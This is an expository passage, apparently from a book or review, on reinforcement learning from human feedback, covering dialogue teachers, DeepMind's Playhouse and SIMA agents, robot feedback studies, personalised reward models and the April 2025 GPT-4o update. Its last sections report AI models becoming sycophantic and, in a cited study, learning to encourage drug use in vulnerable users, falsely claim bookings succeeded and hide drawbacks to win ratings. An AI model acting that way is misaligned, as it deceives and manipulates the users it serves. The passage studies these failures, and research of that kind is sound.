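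With 3-billion-parameter models, the judge preferred the teacher trained by RLHF on whole conversations to the one trained on single turns 82% of the time. With 770-million-parameter models, it did so only 55% of the time, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The researchers' own algorithm did better, at 95% with the larger models and 72% with the smaller ones. It trains the policy to produce conversations that the judge would prefer to the policy's current ones, without using a fixed reward.

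They also tried basing the single-turn labels on actual outcomes. For each pair of remarks, they ran both conversations to the end and labelled the remarks by how the conversations turned out. As measured by a second, smaller judge, this worked no better than asking for an estimate. Lang and colleagues' explanation is that such a label describes what happens if the teacher carries on as before, but training changes how the teacher behaves. The value of a clarifying question, for example, depends on whether the assistant makes good use of the answer, which it may not yet do while it is still learning.

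Labelling whole conversations has its own problems. First, one judgement has to cover about ten turns, so the feedback comes late, as in the shelf example, and the researchers needed a second network to estimate at each turn how the conversation would end. This worked well in a task with a measurable outcome, where a simulated car dealer trained on preferences between conversations got an average reward of 58.6, against 58.4 for one trained directly on the sale price. Second, somebody has to answer the assistant in every practice conversation. Here a language model played the student or customer, so the teacher learned to ask the questions that a *simulated* student responds to.

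## Human feedback on shared physical tasks in a simulated playroom and with robots

A physical task involves far more decisions than a conversation of ten turns. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built agents that control a virtual robot in the Playhouse, a simulated house full of toys and furniture. An agent decides what to do 3.75 times a second, so a five-minute session contains about 1,100 decisions. A person in the same house types requests, such as putting the orange duck on the bedroom shelf or saying what colour the sofa is. In 2022 the team improved these agents with RLHF, using about five million labels. Robots that work beside people have to learn from far fewer labels, and the people change as they get used to the robot.

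### Imitation first

An untrained agent moves at random and talks nonsense, so nobody can usefully rate it. The starting agent, which *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes, therefore learned by copying people. One player, the setter, received a prompt such as "ask the other player to lift something" and turned it into a specific request. The other, the solver, carried it out. The researchers recorded 275,676 five-minute episodes for training and used behaviour cloning, which minimises

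$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}=-\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid o_{\le t})$$

Here $a_t$ is what the human solver did at step $t$, and $o_{\le t}$ is everything the solver had seen and read by then. The agent also learned to tell whether an image and a piece of text came from the same episode, which helped it connect words to objects. With people who weren't trying to make it fail, it succeeded in over 70% of interactions, which was 75% of the human solvers' success rate.

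Imitation limits how well an agent can perform. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) points out that imitation alone does not distinguish human skill from human error. If solvers sometimes drop the duck on the way to the bedroom, the agent learns to drop it sometimes too.

### Marks within an episode

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team then added human feedback in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Raters watched recorded episodes from the solver's viewpoint, moving back and forth through the video, and marked moments of progress or error. If the request was to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, they gave positive marks for picking up the duck and for entering the bedroom, and negative marks for picking up something else or knocking objects over. They also gave positive marks for relevant questions, such as which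 of two balls the setter meant.

The team avoided the usual comparison of two outputs because two free-form sessions, in different houses and with different requests, are hard to compare. Even sessions that start identically soon diverge. Raters instead compared moments within one session. The reward model reads a session $x$ up to time $t$ and returns a utility $U(x_{\le t})$, which estimates how well things are going. For an earlier time $t_1$ and a later time $t_2$, with utilities $U_1$ and $U_2$, the loss is

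$$L=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(U_2-U_1)&\text{if all marks in between are positive}\\-\log\sigma(U_1-U_2)&\text{if all marks in between are negative}\\C\,(U_2-U_1)^2&\text{if there are no marks in between}\end{cases}$$

Training skips any pair of moments with both kinds of mark between them. The first two lines apply the Bradley-Terry formula to two moments instead of two replies, and the team calls this the *inter-temporal Bradley-Terry* model. The third line keeps the utility steady when nothing worth marking has happened, and $C$ sets the weight of that line.

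The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t=U(x_{\le t+1})-U(x_{\le t})$$

Before discounting, these rewards add up to the total change over the episode, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking up the duck and putting it down. The design also deals with late feedback, because the agent gets a reward close to the action that earned it. This matters a lot because the team used a discount factor of 0.96 per step. If a step lasted as long as in the earlier agent, a reward four and a half seconds away was worth only half its full value.

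The method relies on raters to recognise progress. The team warns that an agent may avoid a step that raters have often marked as a mistake, even when that step is the only way to reach the goal. For example, an agent clearing a shelf to make room for the duck could look like it is knocking things about.

Raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, an average of 14 per episode, while InstructGPT's reward model used 33,207 rankings. Most episodes had only one rater, so, as with InstructGPT, researchers had little chance to tell carelessness from real disagreement. Some episodes showed two people playing together. In others, a second person watched the agent and took over when it failed, which gave raters both a mistake and its correction to mark. The researchers also created failures for about a third of the episodes by swapping in an instruction or an answer from another session. Google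 DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports more than 25 years of interaction time with hundreds of participants across the whole project, but gives no exact count.

### Practising with a recording of a person

Reinforcement learning needs far more practice episodes than people can sit through, so the team mostly used recordings in place of a live setter. They recreated the house from a past session and replayed what the human setter had done and typed, while the agent acted freely.

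Raters rewarded the agent for asking which ball the setter meant. But the setter's side of the interaction was a recording, so in practice the reply never depended on the question, and the agent had little chance to learn how to use an answer. This is a cruder form of the difficulty Lang and colleagues had with their simulated students.

The researchers also tried a human model, a second agent trained by behaviour cloning to set tasks as people do. Agents that practised with this artificial setter did as well in live sessions as those that practised with recordings. They also did as well on easier test scenarios, but worse on scenarios from sessions in which people had tried to challenge the agent. The team suspected that the difficulty of the requests explained this gap. A simulated setter can react to the agent, unlike a recording, but it also has to come up with requests as varied and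 awkward as those of real people.

### Results, and what they cost

In live sessions, the people giving instructions judged that the agent succeeded in 89% of its interactions after RLHF. The paper gives this as 93% of the human rate in one place and 92% in another, so human solvers must have succeeded about 96% of the time. The 2021 agent succeeded just over 70% of the time in a separate round of tests, so the gain of nearly 20 percentage points is approximate.

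More controlled comparisons also favored RLHF. On an automated test of putting one object next to another, the imitation agent stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates, and adding RLHF roughly doubled its success rate. The RLHF agent also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters on 162 difficult scenarios taken from real sessions. The team trained another agent by reinforcement learning on hard-coded rewards for six kinds of task. It did well on automated tests of those tasks but badly on the scenarios that people had come up with. This suggests that the benefit came from the learned reward, which covered requests the programmers hadn't anticipated, and not from reinforcement learning alone.

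The agent overtook the average human player at one kind of interaction, building towers. The team collected 55,000 episodes of people asking the imitation agent to build towers, trained a reward model on the raters' marks, trained a new agent, then repeated the process with 66,000 more episodes. According to Google DeepMind, the imitation agent built the requested tower 28% of the time, and the new agents did so 57% of the time after one round and 72% after two. Human players succeeded 61% of the time. At five minutes an episode, the two rounds took about 10,000 hours of play for this one kind of task.

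This is strong evidence that RLHF can work on long interactive tasks when feedback is plentiful, though the gains were larger for moving objects than for answering questions. But the playroom is easier than the shelf example in two ways. The setter says what they want, so the agent doesn't have to infer the goal from what the person is doing. Any stranger can also see whether the duck is on the shelf, so hundreds of people's labels can train one reward model. A robot learning how one particular builder likes to work has neither advantage.

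### Checked tasks and machine judges

DeepMind's later agents use less of this kind of labelling. The SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent built on Gemini, Google's family of language models, that plays commercial video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. SIMA 2 first learns by imitating human players, with some added dialogue and reasoning written by Gemini. It then trains by reinforcement learning on tasks that each come with a program to check success. Human raters still judge performance where such a program is hard to write, and each video gets five ratings because raters disagree.

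The imitation stage is still necessary. Without training on game actions, two Gemini models succeeded on only 3.2% and 7.0% of the programmatic tests. Pretraining on text gave GPT-3 most of what it needed to become InstructGPT, but it doesn't teach a model to control a character in a game.

SIMA 2 learned to play ASKA, a Viking survival game it had never trained on, with almost no human involvement. One Gemini model proposed tasks and another scored videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100. The researchers used human feedback only at the start, when they adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with a small set of human preferences between pairs of attempts. The agent initially got passing scores on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. It eventually passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players.

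However, the same model supplied both the scores and the reward, and Gao and colleagues' results give reason to distrust a score that a policy has trained against. The better evidence is that an agent trained this way, with researchers telling it what to do next, got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) still presents SIMA 2 as DeepMind's general agent for game worlds.

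### Robots have far fewer labels

Roboticists still have good reason to ask people for feedback. A program or a video model can check whether a campfire has gone out, but it is much harder to check whether a worker felt safe when a robot passed behind them. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, 2026) screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 and included 20. To qualify, a study had to use feedback from real participants to train a robot on a particular task, and to measure both how the feedback affected the robot and how the robot affected the people. That last condition excludes many studies, and the search covered only one database, so the 20 studies are only part of the field.

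Ten of the 20 studies were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. The review lists only five larger studies, and their participants did not represent the robots' intended users. Only one study measured trust and one measured perceived safety, which is surprisingly few for robots that share space with people.

With so few labels, researchers usually train the robot before using human feedback, for example by trial and error in simulation or on synthetic feedback from a program that stands in for the rater. Coroiu and colleagues conclude that human feedback alone can't produce a robot that performs well, so people's ratings mainly refine a policy that already works.

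A program that generates synthetic feedback needs a built-in model of how people rate. Suppose that model includes workers' discomfort with how close a robot comes but ignores how fast it is moving. The distance people find comfortable depends on the robot's speed, so the robot would begin its first real session having learned the wrong behavior, and the ratings from a small pilot might not be enough to correct it.

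### When the robot asks

Some projects get more out of a small number of labels by choosing the most informative questions. Coroiu and colleagues found in a virtual-reality experiment that when people answer also matters.

Participants wore a headset and sorted crates by colour in a simulated workshop. A humanoid robot brought unsorted crates and took the sorted ones to a conveyor belt, crossing paths with two other robots. The humanoid stopped automatically if it came within a metre of anyone. Participants used a pop-up to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether it had kept sufficient distance from others. One group could open the pop-up at any time, while the other saw it after every third crate that reached the conveyor belt. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes, and participants then filled in questionnaires on perceived safety, sense of control and cognitive load.

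The researchers recruited 48 people from two DLR sites and randomly assigned them to give feedback either whenever they chose or when prompted. They excluded four people who gave no feedback, which left 23 in the first group and 21 in the second. People who chose when to give feedback gave 5.2 ratings on average, 78% of them positive, while those who were prompted gave 9.2, 93% of them positive.

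To find out which ratings carried more information about perceived safety, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model of each participant's share of positive ratings, $p_i$:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=a+b_1C_i+b_2S_i+b_3K_i+C_i\,(b_4S_i+b_5K_i)$$

$C_i$ is 1 if the participant chose when to answer and 0 otherwise, and $S_i$ and $K_i$ are perceived safety and sense of control on normalised scales. A Bayesian analysis gives a probability distribution for each coefficient, and a 95% credible interval contains 95% of that probability. The important coefficient, $b_4$, measures how much more closely ratings followed perceived safety when participants chose when to answer. It was estimated at 1.0 (95% credible interval 0.13 to 1.9). For prompted ratings, the link with perceived safety ($b_2$) was only 0.07 (-0.41 to 0.57).

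Suppose a person with their group's average share of positive ratings had felt one unit less safe. By the central estimates, that share would fall from 78% to about 55% for someone who chose when to answer, but would stay at about 93% for someone who was prompted. A reward model trained on the prompted ratings would get almost no signal that the second person was uneasy. The interval for $b_4$ is wide, however, so the true difference could be much smaller.

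The evidence on physical danger is weaker. For each rating, the researchers calculated how close the robot had come to a collision in the previous five seconds, using the inverse of the time to collision. They suggest that ratings were more sensitive to safety violations when users chose when to give them. But if a thumbs-up counts as 1, as it appears to, their coefficients for threats to the participant suggest the opposite. The slope was -0.11 for prompted ratings, so thumbs-up became less common as the threat grew. It was 0.16 higher for user-initiated ratings, which makes it slightly positive. The interval for that difference includes zero (-0.01 to 0.35), so it's probably best to draw no conclusion.

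Timing alone may not explain the result on perceived safety. The prompt appeared just after the robot had delivered a crate, when people may have felt pleased with it. And because the robot always stopped before a collision, the distance was always literally "sufficient". Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The experiment compares free timing with only one, rather poorly chosen prompt, and a prompt right after a close pass might have done better than either. The robot also followed a fixed navigation program, so nobody yet knows whether training on the user-initiated ratings would produce a robot that feels safer.

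Leaving the timing to the user makes silence ambiguous. Someone who never opens the pop-up may be content or busy, or may have forgotten it exists.

DeepMind's raters also chose when to give feedback, but they were searching a recording and had no other task, and they made 14 marks for every five minutes. The workers in the experiment had to sort crates as well, and gave 5.2 ratings a session. At that rate, one person would need about 380 sessions to give 2,000 ratings. With fewer than 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models for text did hardly better than chance. A robot may need more or fewer ratings than that, but anyone would probably change their mind about the robot over 380 sessions.

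### Why old labels go stale

Labels go out of date partly because the robot changes. The Interactive Agents Team describes its learned reward as local because it is useful only for judging behaviour close to what the current agent does. Like Anthropic with its chat assistant, DeepMind therefore collected new labels between rounds of tower-building. It could add them to the old ones because what counts as a tower doesn't change.

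While the robot adapts to the feedback, the person also adapts to the robot, and Coroiu and colleagues call the result a non-stationary learning environment. Suppose a new worker gives a thumbs-up to 20 of the first 100 times a robot passes at a distance of 1.5 metres. A month later, the worker is used to the robot and approves of 16 passes out of 20. Pooling all 120 ratings gives an approval rate of 30%, although the current rate is around 80%. More ratings from the first week would lower the estimate further. Discarding the old ratings removes this error but leaves only 20 ratings, which give a 95% interval of roughly 62% to 98%.

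A project with plentiful feedback can discard old labels and still have enough data. When feedback is scarce, the project has to choose between discarding old labels, which leaves its estimate uncertain, and keeping them, which makes it wrong. The standard Bradley-Terry model hides this choice because it treats the change over the month as noise.

Higher ratings also don't necessarily mean that the worker now likes close passes. The worker may have learned to step aside when they hear the robot coming. The reward model would then learn that passing at 1.5 metres is fine, and the robot would startle the next new worker, who doesn't know to step aside. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right, but a record of where the worker was standing might show it.

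An explicit human model can become outdated in the same way. In the shelf example, the robot inferred that the person was building a bookcase because people building one reached for a long panel 80% of the time. Once the builder learns that the robot will fetch long panels, they may wait instead of reaching for them, and the 80% figure would no longer hold. A model that predicted how people adjust to a helper could still use the older observations, but fitting it would require records of people working with a robot that behaves like this one.

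## Fitting an assistant to one person from a few labels

Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, and few people will ever supply that many. But a reward model can learn what most people want from other people's labels, so it needs a new user's labels only to learn how that user's preferences differ.

### An average that suits nobody

Suppose half of an assistant's users want brief answers and half want detailed ones. Each user gives the preferred kind a reward of 4, the other kind 0, and a medium-length answer 2.5. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that people who like brevity pick the brief answer over the detailed one 98% of the time, and people who like detail do so 2% of the time. The pooled labels split 50:50, so a single reward model learns a gap of 0 between the two. The medium answer wins 55% of its pooled comparisons against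 either of the others, so its learned reward is 0.21 higher than theirs. An assistant trained on this reward gives everybody a medium-length answer, which each user rates 2.5, instead of the kind they prefer and would rate 4.

The pooled model also fits the labels exactly, with gaps of 0 and 0.21 reproducing the 50% and the 55%. Collecting more labels therefore wouldn't reveal the two groups unless we also knew who gave each label. If the groups are unequal in size, the pooled ranking can reflect only the majority's preferences. When 70% of users want brevity, the pooled model ranks the brief answer first and the detailed one last.

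Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, produced the same failure in a simulated maze. Some simulated users wanted an agent to go to one place and some to another. The pooled reward averaged the two preferences, and the agent trained on it went to a goal that suited none of the users.

### A latent vector for each user

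Their remedy, variational preference learning (VPL), needs one thing that ordinary RLHF can do without, a record of which labels came from the same person. An encoder network reads a few of a person's labelled pairs and converts them into a *latent vector* $z$, a list of numbers that stands for whatever those pairs reveal about the person's tastes. Nobody decides in advance what each number means. The reward model then scores a reply using both the reply and $z$, and training maximises

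$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\psi(z\mid D_u)}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w,z)-r_\phi(x,y_l,z)\big)-\eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\psi(z\mid D_u)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

$D_u$ is the set of pairs labelled by user $u$, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected replies in one of those pairs. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry objective with $z$ added. The encoder $q_\psi$ outputs a bell-shaped distribution over vectors, which should be wide when the pairs give little information about the user. The second term, weighted by $\eta$, penalises differences between that distribution and $p(z)$, which describes users in general before they have labelled anything.

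A policy that takes $z$ as an input can then serve many users, but the scale of the learned reward can differ between them. If a user always makes the same choice, a reward gap of 10 and a gap of 100 explain the labels about equally well. One user's learned rewards can therefore be ten times larger than another's for no good reason, and they will dominate training. Poddar and colleagues replaced the raw reward with the predicted probability that the user would prefer a given outcome to a sample of others, which always lies between 0 and 1.

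The researchers tested VPL on language models with simulated users, some of whom judged replies only by helpfulness and others only by honesty. With GPT-2, a small, old model, VPL predicted these users' choices 75% of the time, against 50% for a pooled reward model. With four kinds of user, the figures were 61% and 53%. The two-user test favors VPL because the researchers kept only the pairs of replies on which the two kinds of user disagreed, and a pooled model can hardly do better than chance on those. When every label came from one kind of user, VPL did no worse than the pooled model, with both at 77%.

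In the helpfulness and honesty tests, the researchers set $\eta$ to 0. Without the penalty, the encoder can narrow its distribution until it expresses almost no uncertainty. The accuracy figures therefore don't show that VPL's uncertainty about a user was reliable in those tests.

### Practising on invented users

Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) dispenses with the separate encoder. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, put the user's labelled pairs into a language model's prompt, followed by the new question, and trained the model to answer accordingly. Each user is a separate task, and the model practises inferring a user's other preferences from a few labels. Researchers call this *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. The loss is

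$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,D_u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,D_u)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,D_u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x,D_u)}-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)^2\right]$$

The two logarithms are the same as in DPO's loss, except that the policy is now also conditioned on $D_u$. DPO keeps widening the gap between them as long as the labels agree, whereas this variant, called IPO, trains toward a fixed gap of $1/2\lambda$.

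Training this way requires many people who have each labelled many pairs. Singh and colleagues knew of no suitable public dataset, so they used invented people. For their largest test, called Roleplay, they combined age, gender and region, and generated 30 short personas for each combination, 1,500 in all. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote questions for them. Some were questions anyone might ask, and others suited a particular trait, such as a question about retirement for an older person. To get answers that really differed, the researchers had a model list several viewpoints on a question and then write an answer from each.

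A language model then chose the answer that each persona would prefer. It judged every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and the researchers discarded pairs where its choice changed.

The short personas often didn't contain enough detail to determine which response the person would prefer. A persona with no stated diet might prefer a vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. So GPT-4o went through a set of pairs for each persona. When the description determined the choice, GPT-4o labelled the pair accordingly. Otherwise, it chose at random and added a line to the description so that later choices would be consistent. The labels then came from the finished description. Singh and colleagues argue that the random choices also make personas less stereotyped, because their tastes no longer depend only on what GPT-4o associates with, say, a Swiss financial analyst.

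This refinement cut the average entropy (unpredictability) of a label from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. That is about the difference between a 66:34 split and a 97:3 split, so the personas went from fairly erratic to almost perfectly consistent. The researchers also regenerated data when personas disagreed with one another too much. Real people are probably less consistent than these personas and may have less in common.

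GPT-4o judged FSPO's answers for personas left out of FSPO's training. It read each persona's description and chose between the personalised answer and one from the original model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters.

| Method | Labels from the new persona | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled preference training (IPO) | 0 | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 1 | 65.7% |
| FSPO | 2 | 69.3% |
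| FSPO | 4 | 72.1% |
| FSPO | 8 | 82.6% |

With four labels from a new persona, FSPO did no better than a pooled model, which was trained on everybody's labels and given none from that persona. FSPO did better only with eight. VPL scored 67.3% in the same test, below the pooled model. FSPO's score rose to 90.3% when the model first wrote a description of the user and then used it to answer. The original model scored 90.9% when given the true description.

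Eight two-way choices can distinguish at most $2^8=256$ kinds of user, too few to identify one persona among 1,500. FSPO evidently didn't have to identify the exact persona, because personas overlap and an answer about weekend plans depends on only a few of a persona's traits. The questions may also have helped, since a question about retirement is evidence of the user's age before they have labelled anything.

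Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 real people, evenly split by gender and continent. Each labelled 9 pairs and then compared answers to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned to imitate answers from the synthetic dataset 72.3% of the time. So training on invented people carries over to real ones, at least for requests for recommendations when the answers are similar in length and format.

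It is unclear how much of that success came from personalisation, because the human study had no pooled preference model for comparison. With synthetic users, the pooled model had beaten the original model 72.4% of the time without any personal labels. Some of the 68.2% could come from ordinary preference training that makes answers better for everyone.

### Smaller gains on real people's labels

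*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution. It tested several personalised reward models on PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with language models and their choices between replies. It used data from 1,287 people, with about six conversations each. The models were trained on half of the people, then adapted to each of the others using half of that person's conversations.

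Their own method writes each user's reward as a weighted sum of two shared reward functions:

$$r_u(x,y)=w_{u,1}\,\phi_1(x,y)+w_{u,2}\,\phi_2(x,y)$$

A new user's labels change only the two weights, so the model is less likely to overfit to a few labels. The starting weights are trained to work well after one small adjustment, with more emphasis on users the model predicts badly.

For new PRISM users, the pooled model predicted 64.2% of choices, VPL 64.0% and the new method 65.2%. Part of that one-point gain came from using a newer pretrained model. The new method reached 64.9% with the older one, which the pooled model apparently also used. Training on other users' pooled labels had raised accuracy by nearly five points, from 59.5%, so pooling helped far more than personalising on this dataset. The gain from the new method was a little larger on a set of Reddit summaries with 50 labels per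 new user, at 69.0% against 67.8% with the older pretrained model. That fits Cai and colleagues' explanation that PRISM has too few labels per person, though PRISM's users may also agree on most of what a model can predict.

Singh and colleagues report a very different result on PRISM. FSPO predicted 82.8% of choices, compared with 61.7% for pooled training. Cai and colleagues didn't test FSPO, and the two papers may have split the data differently, so it's too early to treat 82.8% as the level personalisation can reach.

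More labels don't guarantee an improvement. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), two reward models that each combined several expert networks became less accurate for new synthetic users after adapting to 50 examples from each user.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from pairs of answers, in which one covers the points that mattered to a particular user and the other avoids them. The highest score in any of its three subject areas was 75.9%, by Gemini 3 Flash, which was given no information about the user. VPL scored between 58% and 67%. These results show that a model can do well on a test of personalisation by using general judgement. Human raters had also found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful in general, and Ma and colleagues attribute part of the model's success to the overlap between what one user wants and what most people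 want. The dataset has only one question per user, so it provides little evidence about learning from a few labels.

### Choosing what to ask

Eight labels are worth more if they answer the right questions. A standard approach is to ask the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty about the user most. For a question with answer $y$, the expected reduction is

$$I(z;y)=H(y)-\mathbb{E}_z\big[H(y\mid z)\big]$$

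where $H$ is entropy, measured here in bits. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second is how unpredictable it would be to someone who already knew the user's tastes.

Suppose the assistant initially treats a new user as equally likely to prefer brief or detailed answers, with the same rewards as before. If it asks the user to choose between a brief answer and a detailed one, both choices are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. Knowing the user's taste would make the choice 98% predictable and reduce the entropy to 0.13 bits, so the choice provides 0.87 bits of information about that taste. The assistant could instead offer a brief answer and a medium one. Users who like brevity choose the brief answer 82% of the time, and users who like detail choose it 8% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.46 bits, just over half as much information as the first question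 provides.

The assistant could also ask the user to choose between two paraphrases of the same brief answer. The choice would be as hard to predict as in the first question, but it wouldn't reveal which kind of user is answering, because both kinds would pick each paraphrase half the time. A method that selects questions only by how unpredictable their answers are would rate the two questions equally.

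Poddar and colleagues used this criterion with VPL in 2024. Their program sampled sets of questions and kept the set with the largest expected gain. In simulated control tasks, they report that the chosen questions did as well as random ones with half as many labels, and in one place they say that about 2 chosen questions did as well as about 8 random ones. They choose the set once, after training, and give every new user the same questions. This takes little computation, but the second question can't depend on the answer to the first. Kaufmann and colleagues list other ways to learn from fewer labels, including data augmentation, which creates extra training examples from existing ones, and semi-supervised learning, which also uses unlabelled data.

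The value of an informative question depends on the kinds of users the assistant assumes exist. For example, an assistant might assume that each user wants either brief or detailed answers to everything, when the actual user wants brief answers to factual questions but detailed recipes. If the assistant asks about a recipe and the user picks the detailed version, the assistant becomes 98% sure that the user always wants detail. A second recipe question raises that to 99.97%, but the assistant is still wrong about what the user wants for every factual question.

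### Unfamiliar people, and people who act

FSPO had a milder version of this problem when writing film and book reviews. With eight labels, its win rate was 80.4% for the kinds of user in its training data, but 73.6% for users who combined familiar traits in a new way, such as wanting reviews to be both short and negative. The win rate would presumably be lower still for someone whose taste was entirely unfamiliar.

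Cai and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between users from the training set and new ones, but they had split a single pool of people at random, so the new users resembled the old ones. For the worst-predicted tenth of users, their method was right only about 38% of the time. Some of that is chance, since this group was picked for its low scores, and when each person has few test pairs, some scores will always fall below 50%. The group may also include people whose tastes the two shared reward functions can't represent.

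Personalisation can also worsen sycophancy, a known fault of human feedback. A user who rewards flattery in eight comparisons will get an assistant that flatters them. Poddar and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest letting designers list topics on which the assistant should not adapt to the user.

Household robots also need to learn people's tastes. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that arrives with general training and must learn where its new owners keep things and what they would rather it didn't do. VPL can handle part of this. In one of Poddar and colleagues' simulations, a robot put a bowl in whichever of five places its user preferred. It needed only the user's ranking of the five places, because nobody else was moving around the room.

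In the shelf example, a latent vector could record that a builder likes the screws sorted first and wants the robot to keep its distance. These preferences last, but the choice between a bookcase and a shoe rack changes from job to job. Answering eight comparisons at the start of every job would take the builder longer than telling the robot which one to build. Like an ordinary reward model, the vector also doesn't predict what the builder will do. If two builders with identical vectors were handed the wrong board, one might fit it anyway and the other might put it down and start again.

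## User ratings in ChatGPT, and what a rating means when the rater is unknown

Personalised reward models need labels from each user, and chat services can easily collect them through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below each reply. Unlike paid labellers, the people who press these buttons are asking about their own problems. But the company doesn't know what they could check, what mood they were in, or whether they would still approve of the reply a month later.

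### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had recognised a problem and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

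OpenAI explained the following day in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The longer account, from 2 May, describes how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether replies are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Among other changes, it also used fresher data and altered how memory was used. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in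 some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Changes that are harmless separately can easily make a model more flattering when combined. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.5 above a flattering one, and each of two changes adds 0.3 to the flattering reply's total. Either change alone leaves the frank reply 0.2 ahead, but both together put the flattering reply 0.1 ahead, so training pushes the model towards it.

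The two accounts leave it unclear how new the ratings were. The April one describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of teaching models how to behave, whereas the May one calls the signal additional. Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, thought this was the first time the company had added such a reward. In a comment reproduced in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, he called any use of thumbs-up data risky because he doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. Neither account reports an experiment that removed only this signal, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy it caused.

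Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI launched the new version because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

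The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattering users would have looked like an improvement. Bai and colleagues had guarded against a similar problem by scoring their policy on a second reward model, trained on different comparisons. A second reward model wouldn't help if the people who labeled both sets of comparisons liked flattery.

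OpenAI said it would let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and would give hands-on testing more weight. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, to test some models with volunteers before launch, and to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Long-term satisfaction is difficult to measure this way, because a button pressed seconds after reading a reply is weak evidence of it.

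### Training on users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied this kind of training in a controlled setting in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to be safe, and had it talk to other language models that played users and rated its replies. They then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which works with individual replies marked good or bad and so doesn't need the pairs that DPO uses.

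They wrote four kinds of conversation in which they expected ratings to reward bad behaviour, with 128,000 different starting points:

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see | Claim that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
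| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion in the question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training, despite its earlier safety training. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

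Few real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users gameable. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied that they were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't indicate that the gameable users were gullible.

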